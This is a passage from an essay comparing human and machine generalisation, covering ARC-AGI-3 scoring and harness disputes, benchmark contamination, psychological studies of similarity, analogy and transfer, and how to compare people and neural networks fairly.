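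RHAE combines how far an agent gets with how few actions it uses. A score of 40 per cent can mean that an agent finished three levels of five at the human pace and then got stuck, or that it finished all five with 58 per cent more actions than the baseline. The blogger momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the baseline is noisy and that squaring penalises agents below human level for no reason. ARC Prize defends squaring on the grounds that an agent that blundered through with twice the human number of actions would otherwise still get half marks. Squaring makes weak agents look weaker, but it cannot explain scores below 1 per cent. An agent that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7 per cent.

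### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, though its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 458. Each person was paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and received the same minimal prompt as the models. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

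ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least one person solved each game, whereas the machine figure is an efficiency score (RHAE). In the published data for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI has estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on RHAE for these games, which are easier than the private ones.

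The baseline is also more demanding on later levels, because it includes only the people who completed them. In one public game, two of the 12 players completed the last level, so the "median human" for that level comes from the best sixth of players. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline everywhere, but changed to the median because a single lucky run could distort the scores.

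### From half a per cent to a hundred

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps unpublished but has to send to the companies' servers to run the test. The table gives the official scores. The standard harness and the provider adapter are two ways of connecting a model to the games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
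| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. If that figure covers every level, it must describe runs with the adapter, because a model that beat the median so often could not score as low as 62.7.

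*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. In the final round of the open competition on ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25 per cent of the private puzzles, compared with 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the system ran offline, so it could not use a large commercial model during the test. Three other teams also passed 85 per cent. In the separate competition on ARC-AGI-3, the best entry scored 72.56 per cent.

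Chen's puzzles were new to the system, but their format had been public since 2019. A competition entry built for that format can show generalisation to new rules within it, which is narrower than what Chollet meant by developer-aware generalisation.

### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls what information it receives and keeps, and what actions it can take, during a test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn.

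OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

ARC Prize kept its harness plain because a harness can contain the solution. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize tried them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and play, so its failure on the other game suggests that the harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

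A harness called Schema had a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far, and plan in this copy of the game before making moves in the real one. It scored about 99 per cent on the public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar score from a general-purpose toolkit that let a model search its own history with code. The stronger objection to these results is that the public games were available to anyone who built a harness. ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. Critics also say that such systems sidestep the test because moves inside the copy are not counted. This objection is weaker, since the rules must still be discovered before they can be written down, and people also try out moves in their heads.

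In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He accepts that different companies will use different settings, as long as the settings and costs are reported. By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score.

It seems right to allow a harness that lets the model keep its memories from one move to the next, because the human testers kept theirs, so the model's conditions are closer to the human ones. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under one set of rules, although those rules suit some models better than others.

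Astra's score did not come from the adapter alone, despite the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the same two settings, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the semi-private ones. Under the standard harness, the gap between the two models was 55 points. Constantin is right that many reports compared Astra's score with the adapter to Sol's without it. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best standard score, so for this model, keeping a good record of the game mattered more than thinking harder about each move.

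### Visual priors and the choice of games

The games suit people in several ways. People designed and tested them, and ARC Prize discarded any game that fewer than two testers could finish. The screen is a flat picture, and Chollet himself notes that humans are excellent at two-dimensional navigation and shape-packing but practically helpless in four dimensions. A tester sees a maze at a glance, whereas a model receives it as text describing thousands of cells. ARC Prize leaves out language, numbers and cultural symbols to make the comparison fair, but objects that bounce or fall still favour people, who have spent their lives around such objects.

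This objection limits what the human scores show. There could be another set of games, equally simple to describe, that machines can solve easily but people can't solve at all, and ARC Prize's procedure would have rejected every one. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that current models fail, so a large gap between people and models at launch is partly a result of selection, like the accuracy drops in WILDS.

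The text format is much weaker as an explanation of the machines' early failures, because Astra also received the games as text and evidently did not need human eyesight to play better than people do. ARC Prize says Astra turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the pieces.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that Chollet's approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test may measure only aptitude for that class. This doubt applies to high scores as well as low ones. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's result amounts to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

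### Preparing for the format

ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models for the first two versions of ARC-AGI. As with the tax law test, a company can have a model generate practice items, in this case millions of puzzles whose answers a program can check. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. That is ARC's colour code, but the prompt contained only the numbers. o3 had also trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before its breakthrough.

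The third version has stronger defences. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones use mostly different mechanics. The designers also compared games in pairs, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

These measures protect the individual games but cannot hide the format. By September, developers had known for months that a test would involve a 64-by-64 grid, a handful of keys, no instructions and a score based on the number of moves. A tester who walked in off the street in San Francisco knew none of this. A company could have trained a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind, and outsiders cannot tell from Astra's score alone how much such practice contributed. A hidden test set is therefore not enough to establish developer-aware generalisation, which depends on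 what the developers prepared for.

A change of format would be more informative. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores from its first days, before anyone can practise, will be better evidence of learning from little experience than scores from six months later.

### What an action count leaves out

RHAE covers only part of Chollet's denominator, because it counts the experience a player gathers inside the game but not any earlier experience. It also leaves out computation, although ARC Prize reports the cost beside each score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Testers got through about nine games in a session, so they were paid less than $21 a game, even with the bonus. The comparison is rough, since the fee paid for the testers' time and the $18,817 paid for computing, but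 the model cost more per game even though it used few moves.

The results show that a machine can enter a game it has never played, without instructions, work out the rules and the goal as it plays, and finish in fewer moves than the typical person who finishes. In March, the *ARC-AGI-3* report still described the reasoning of such models as tied to the domains they had trained on. On these games at least, machines no longer need more trial and error than people do.

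The action count does not measure how much experience a learner needs before it can do this. Astra started its first game after pretraining on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The testers had decades of experience seeing, moving and handling things, and some had probably played many video games.

Small systems can solve some of the older ARC puzzles with little prior data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer with no pretraining. It trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles and none of the test answers. It solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Both systems were built for ARC puzzles, and neither could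 hold a conversation or play ls20.

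## How people generalise and where they fail

ARC Prize's testers could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within minutes. This fits the common view, shared by Ilievski and colleagues, that people excel at generalising from a few examples. But students often fail to use a solution they memorised a few minutes earlier. To explain both results, psychologists have studied how people judge new cases by their similarity to old ones, by simple rules, or by abstract patterns that carry over to new material.

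### Similarity

Suppose a walker eats a berry from an unfamiliar bush and falls ill. She will avoid berries of nearly the same colour and worry less about very different ones. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for how such caution fades:

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where g is the probability of extending what was learned about one item to another, d is the distance between the items in psychological space, and k sets how fast g falls. If g halves over one unit of distance, it is a quarter at two units and an eighth at three.

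Psychological space is a map on which items that people find alike lie close together. It can differ from any physical scale, and Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?*, give the example of musical pitch, where people generalise more between notes an octave apart. Researchers usually draw the map from people's similarity judgments. Shepard's method assumed only that similarity falls with distance, so the exponential shape of that fall came from the data.

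Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain why the curve has this shape. The bad berry belongs to some kind of plant whose berries cover a stretch of the colour scale, but the walker doesn't know where the stretch starts or how long it is. If it is 10 units long and could lie anywhere around the first berry, it also covers a berry 4 units away with probability 1 − 4/10, or 60 per cent. For a stretch of 20 units the figure is 80 per cent, and for one of 4 units it is zero. The walker has to average over all the possible lengths. Suppose the prior density for a length s is e^(−s). Longer stretches are more likely to include the first berry, so once she has eaten it the density becomes s·e^(−s), and

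g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) · s·e^(−s) ds = e^(−d),

with the integral running from d to infinity. Other reasonable priors give a curve close to this one.

Early tests of the law used small sets of simple items, such as colours and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used 360 photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. They told 2,406 people in the United States that, for instance, the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme, and asked how likely the animal in another was to have it. These answers and an older set of similarity ratings, 605,019 judgments in total, supported the law. However, the similarity ratings only partly predicted the enzyme answers, with a correlation of 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since each pair of pictures got only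 about nine ratings of each kind, but people may also have used what they knew about plants.

Shepard also found the law in pigeons, and *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same curve for bees that had learned to find a reward near a landmark. Since the law isn't specific to people, it can't explain why people would generalise better than other learners.

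### Four numbers and the size principle

Similarity also depends on which property a person compares. The number 16 is close to 17 in size, but it resembles 32 in being a power of two. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) describes a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100, and players see a few of the accepted numbers and guess the others. When 16 was the only example, the eight players thought most numbers were fairly similar in their chances of being accepted, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the program would accept the other powers of two and reject everything else.

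Logic does not require this, because all four numbers are also even. Tenenbaum explains the players' confidence by assuming that they treat the examples as random draws from the set of accepted numbers. If a rule h accepts |h| numbers, the probability of drawing n particular examples is

P(examples given h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ,

provided that h accepts them all. A rule that accepts fewer numbers therefore gains more from each example that fits it. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

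| Rule | Numbers accepted | Probability of drawing 16 | Probability of drawing 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1,296 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/6,250,000 |

One example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 8. Four examples favour it by a factor of about 4,800, because a program that accepts every even number would be unlikely to produce four powers of two in a row.

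To judge a new number, a player adds up the probabilities of all the rules that accept it. When one rule is much more probable than the rest, the answers are nearly all-or-nothing. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, many rules are still plausible. "From 16 to 23" accepts 8 numbers and "from 15 to 24" accepts 10, so the examples are only 2.4 times as likely under the narrower range. Adding up many overlapping ranges gives probabilities that decline gradually on both sides of the examples, as the players' ratings did. On this Bayesian account, one calculation produces both rule-like and similarity-like judgements. The account explained 91 per cent of the variation in the players' ratings, compared with 74 per cent for similarity alone and 47 per cent for a model that always chose the narrowest rule.

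The size principle needs a good prior to pick the right rule. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only the four numbers shown, so the examples favour it over "powers of two" by a factor of five. People ignore this rule because it seems absurd to them before they see any examples. Tenenbaum's model doesn't consider it because he left it off his list of 5,083 candidate rules. The model shows how people could use their expectations efficiently, but explains much less about where those expectations come from.

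The inference also depends on how the examples were chosen. If a player had picked 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the program had merely accepted them, all four would have been accepted under either rule, so they would give no reason to prefer powers of two.

### What mistakes reveal

A simple rule and a comparison with remembered examples often lead to the same correct answer, so Thalmann and Schulz study people's errors.

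Researchers trained people and rats to sort patterns that varied in two features. In one version, a single feature determined the category. In the other, the category depended on both features, roughly as if a pattern belonged to category A whenever the two values added up to more than 1. People and rats learned both versions equally well. On new patterns, the rats did about as well in both versions, but people did much worse when they had to combine the features. This is what we would expect if the rats compared each new pattern with old ones while people looked for a rule. In such a task, a learner can keep using a one-feature rule for a long time, because it gets 75 per cent of cases right if both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

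People also learn straight-line relations faster than curved ones, and sometimes treat a curve as a straight line. With more practice, they tend to switch from applying a rule to comparing new cases with examples they remember. When a different feature starts to matter, they find it hard to stop attending to the old one.

Thalmann and Schulz add abstract rules as another mechanism. Seven-month-old infants can recognise the pattern ABA in new syllables. Adults who learned to sort sets of bars by whether their lengths were in order could apply the same rule to the brightness of circles.

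Laboratory evidence supports the conclusion that people generalise well when a simple rule about a noticeable feature is enough, and may need thousands of examples when it is not. But this evidence probably understates how well people generalise in daily life. Experimenters choose complicated categories because simple rules fail on them, and nobody has counted how often simple rules fail outside the laboratory.

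### The cost of a complicated representation

A preference for simple rules could be a sensible policy for any learner with limited data. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* connects human generalisation with a standard idea from machine learning, which is to choose the model M that minimises

length of M + length of the data when described with the help of M.

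A curve that passes through every data point leaves no errors to describe, but the curve itself needs a long description. A straight line that misses a few points can have a shorter total description, counting both the line and its errors, and it is less likely to have fitted noise.

*Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (Fang and Sims, 2025, *Nature Communications*) applies a similar idea to learning from rewards. Its model learns to earn rewards, with a penalty for complicated internal representations. If red mushrooms earn a reward whatever their shape, the model will store the colour and drop the shape, so it will treat a red mushroom of a new shape like the others. In two experiments, models with the penalty generalised about as well as people, and conventional models did not. Dropping the shape would cause trouble if shape began to matter, which fits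 people's difficulty in switching to a new feature. Sims (2018) had derived Shepard's law from the related assumption that perception has limited capacity and should avoid serious errors.

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports six experiments in which people learned worse when they had more possible goals to keep track of, but better when a simple rule could summarise the goals. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports that people preferred simple explanations more strongly than artificial neural networks did on the same tasks. These results make it plausible that complexity counts against a representation, but they don't show that the brain calculates any particular penalty, since several formulas would favour simple representations.

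### The general and the tumour

In the radiation problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The table combines three of their experiments.

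| What the students received | Students | Solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story to read, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| A story about a parade, where the general splits the army for a different reason, with a hint | 45 | 49% |
| The story memorised with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The story memorised with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |

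The hint was only that an earlier story might help, not how. Students who memorised three stories recalled on average 32 to 34 of the 43 points in the general's story, whether or not they got the hint. They knew the story and could apply it, but without the hint most didn't notice that it was relevant. When students who had memorised only the general's story later got a hint, the share who had found a solution rose from 41 to 76 per cent. The groups were small, but Pedone (2001) gives similar figures as typical of this research: about 10 per cent of people find the solution with no story, 30 per cent with one, and a further 50 per cent after a hint.

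Seeing the tumour problem before the story did not help students notice the connection. In another experiment, 22 students came up with the general's solution of splitting the army themselves, but only 9 of them went on to solve the tumour problem, even though the instructions suggested using the earlier problem.

People can reuse solutions more easily when the tasks come in one series. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, found that 38 participants applied strategies from training tasks to new ones. Reusing a solution was harder for the students in the story experiments, because a military story in a memory test gave them little reason to think of medicine.

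### Four cards

Peter Wason's selection task, from 1966, tests whether people apply a logical rule in any setting. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten typically gets this right. Many choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

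Familiar content can make a logical problem much easier. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked 40 students in Florida to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. Twenty-nine students correctly chose the beer and 16 cards, and none solved an abstract version. If people had a general rule of logic and used it wherever it applied, the two versions should have been about equally easy.

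But the versions differ in more than familiarity. In the bar, the student accepts the rule and looks for people who break it, whereas with the letters the student has to find out whether the rule is true. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that turning over the 4 is a reasonable way to gather evidence about an everyday regularity, because such regularities usually concern rare things. On that view, people who choose A and 4 are applying a habit that works well elsewhere to a puzzle it does not suit. I find this convincing as a defence of their general intelligence, but their answer is still wrong.

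### What training and schooling carry over

Psychologists call it near transfer when practice improves performance on similar tasks, and far transfer when it improves performance on quite different ones. Training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, produces large gains on the practised tasks. According to Thalmann and Schulz, however, the gains do not extend to reasoning tests, and one study found none even on very similar memory tasks. Far transfer might seem likely here because people with more working memory also tend to reason better.

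They suggest that people transfer a shared representation rather than a strengthened mental process. For example, a flute player who takes up the piano can already read music. By this account, the general's story should help a student with the tumour problem only once the student sees that both involve dividing a force.

Several years of varied school lessons seem to produce broader gains than weeks of practice on one memory game. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by about 1 to 5 points. Some of that gain may be near transfer, because schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of taking tests.

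### Which people

Most of these findings come from narrow groups. Gick and Holyoak tested undergraduates, and Marjieh and colleagues recruited online workers in one country. Tests of other groups suggest there is no single human level of generalisation.

Experience changes what people count as similar. When Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked people to sort physics problems, beginners grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as slopes or springs. Advanced physicists grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy. An expert could therefore group a slope problem with a spring problem that seems unrelated to a beginner.

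Children sometimes generalise better than adults. Lucas and colleagues (2014) showed participants a machine that lit up only when certain objects were on it together. Preschool children were more willing than adults to expect that new objects would also work in combination. Adults tended to return to the more common assumption that each object works alone, so their greater experience made them slower to accept an unusual rule.

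Culture affects which familiar solutions a person can apply to a new problem. Chen, Mo and Honomichl (2004) gave American and Chinese students problems whose solutions resembled those in folk tales. American students did better on a problem about finding the way out of a cave, whose solution resembles the trail in "Hansel and Gretel". Chinese students did better on a weighing problem that resembles a Chinese tale about using a boat to weigh an elephant. A test with only one of these problems would have favoured the group that grew up with the matching story.

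## Giving people and machines the same test

In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students did much better on the tumour problem once they heard that an earlier story might help. If a researcher gave this hint to only one of two groups, the researcher could not tell from their scores which group was better at using analogies. Comparisons between people and machines often have the same flaw, because the two rarely take a test with the same instructions, practice and ways of answering.

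### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a given test, while competence is what it can do under suitable conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and one who gets lost in a long sentence may have run out of memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, observes that psychologists rely on this distinction when studying infants and animals, but that researchers almost never use it when comparing people with machines.

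Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed babies objects that appeared to float without support. The babies stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported things to fall.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, a failure that his vocal tract could not explain.

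### Three ways to make a comparison fairer

Firestone first recommends giving machines the same limits as humans. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network misidentify what it shows. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees a screen through imperfect eyes, so this error need not reflect a profound difference in how the two process images. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would fool networks even after the picture had passed through a model of the retina. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, the changes had to add doglike features, and people who saw the picture only briefly also called it a dog.

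Researchers can also give people the same limits as machines. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person would call such a pattern meaningless, but the network has to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, their choices matched the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

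Identical conditions are sometimes unfair, and in those cases Firestone recommends fitting the task to each learner. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how they measured the "recognition gap". If 90 per cent of people recognise one crop and only 20 per cent recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines, and Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack. But the team had chosen the crops at the point where human recognition fell sharply. When a later study used a network to choose the crops, the network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one.

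One difference remained after all three adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Neither visual acuity, which Kim's team ruled out, nor the choice of answers, which was the same for people and networks, can explain the human advantage. Firestone reasonably accepts this as a limitation of those networks, though the result does not show that other designs share it.

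### Biases against machines

A fair comparison also needs an accurate picture of people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that critics examine the machine's performance sceptically but rarely examine the human performance they compare it with.

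This charge is partly justified. Most people fail Wason's card problem, Lake and Baroni's participants made mistakes in the invented language, and ARC Prize's figure of 100 per cent for humans on ARC-AGI-3 combined the successes of many testers. Anyone who expects a machine to be perfectly systematic, or to solve every game, is asking for more than most people can do.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two further biases. They call the first auxiliary oversight, which is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability when something else may have caused the failure. They give several examples of such causes:

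- The test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking any question. This second method often gave better results, so some models tracked the grammar but were poor at answering questions about it.
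- The model may not get enough computation. A model that has to answer at once can fail a problem that it solves when it may write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper.
- Another process may interfere. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It developed a general method, but memorised answers kept spoiling its test results until further training removed them.

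The second bias they describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is assuming that a machine's solution cannot be general because people solve the problem differently. A network that adds numbers by a method nobody teaches in school can still add any two numbers, unlike a table of memorised sums, which fails on any sum it does not contain. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, because we know them best, but they object to treating the human method as part of the definition of the ability.

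### The risk of testing too generously

The opposite mistake is to credit models with abilities they lack. If competence means what a system can do under ideal conditions, someone determined to defend a model can blame every failure on the conditions. Help in a prompt can also give away part of the answer, as when the SCAN prompt showed a model how to break up the commands.

Millière and Rathkopf themselves suggest that attributing human qualities to models too readily may be the more irresponsible error. They count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. The second condition is often hard to apply because researchers disagree about what an ability includes.

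A prompt that only explains the task should also work on new items that its author did not have in mind. If the same prompt produces high scores in a system known to lack the ability, the prompt is probably supplying the answers. It must also still be possible for the system to fail the test, as Nim failed to learn the grammar of sign language.

For some purposes, performance matters more than competence. A hospital choosing a program to read X-rays needs to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own machines, and an excellent result under ideal conditions does not show that. But the claim that machines generalise worse than people is usually about competence, so both have to be tested under comparable conditions.

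### Recognising distorted pictures

Object recognition is a good case for comparison because researchers can show the same pictures to people and networks. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, took particular care to equalise the conditions. Their networks had learned 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, but people naturally say "dog", so the researchers grouped the labels into 16 everyday categories and had both people and networks choose among them. They showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, because the networks processed each picture in a single pass, while people who look for longer can reconsider.

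The experiments used twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human trials, with five or six people in most experiments. People and the three networks did about equally well on pictures without colour or with altered colours. People did better on all the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and clearly for blur, rotation and random noise. At high levels of noise, one network called almost every picture a bottle. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), notes that people were still 50 to 60 per cent correct at a noise level where the networks were at chance, which is 6.25 per cent with 16 choices.

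Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on, but the training hardly helped with other distortions. The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise. The researchers had only informal evidence of how well people cope with salt-and-pepper noise, but the participants had no training on either kind.

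People have spent their lives looking at things through rain, snow and darkness. They also have blurry peripheral vision, and Firestone cites work in which networks given a humanlike fovea, the small central area of sharp vision, became more robust to distortion. The 2018 results therefore show that those networks generalised worse from the pictures they had seen, but not how much of the human advantage comes from a better way of learning.

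Another study was more favourable to networks. *Can Deep Neural Networks Rival Human Ability to Generalize* (Kubilius, Kar and colleagues, 2018) found that networks matched or beat people on most distortions, including swirled pictures and pictures cut into blocks and shuffled. People did better on blurred pictures, as in the Geirhos experiments, and on sketches, cartoons and line drawings. The task was easier than Geirhos's because participants chose between two answers instead of sixteen, and Kubilius and colleagues acknowledge that a harder version might reveal more differences.

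They also found out why the networks did badly on drawings. They retrained only the last step of each network, a simple classifier that turns the network's internal features into an answer. Once this classifier had seen examples of every style, the networks did as well as people or better. The networks trained on photographs therefore already had the features needed to recognise a cartoon elephant, but they lacked the participants' experience of cartoons.

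### How far the gap closed

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks, 17 sets of altered pictures and 90 people. This time the best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The largest improvement came from more training data. Standard networks had learned from about a million pictures, and the most robust ones from 14 million to 940 million.

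People again saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The networks beat them under that limit, but people might have done better with more time. The largest training collections may also have included many pictures like those in the test, as with CLIP and sketches. These networks are now five years old, and current systems may do better.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa:

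κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the pictures. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. If they each still get 80 right but never fail on the same picture, they agree on only 60 per cent and κ is −0.25.

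In the 2021 experiments, the networks' mistakes differed substantially from people's, although networks of very different designs tended to make the same mistakes as one another. Training on more pictures often made their mistakes more like people's, but differences remained.

Failing on different pictures from people does not show that the networks recognise objects less well, and to conclude that it does would be mechanistic chauvinism. But the difference matters to anyone who supervises such a system, because people tend to check most carefully the cases they find difficult themselves. When error consistency is low, those cases are a poor guide to where the network will go wrong.

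### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man beside the shelves holds are rusty", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", although "man" and "shelves" come in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison in 2023. Only the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test.

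When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The models succeeded even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been given in the original experiment.

The examples could have taught the models to handle nesting, rather than merely explaining the task, but the training could have done the same for the people, so this possibility is no reason to return to the original conclusion. A few examples are also far too little to teach a model English grammar from scratch, so most of the knowledge it used must have come from pretraining.

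### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Other disputes are harder to settle by giving people and models the same help. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models equalled or beat the average person on new analogy problems. In one type of problem, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed the order of the alphabet. If the new alphabet starts R, F, M, A, T, then RFM becomes RFT by the same rule. The models did worse on the altered problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

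Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf add that people must also keep track of positions, but may have little trouble doing so when they can look back at the printed alphabet. The need to count could therefore lower the models' scores much more than people's.

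This explanation is plausible and testable. A researcher can show a model the shuffled alphabet and ask which letter comes two places after M. If the model can't answer, its failure on the analogies is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. If it can answer but still fails the analogies, trouble with counting is a poor explanation. Success with a Python interpreter would also be informative, because a model has to work out the rule before it can write a program that applies it.

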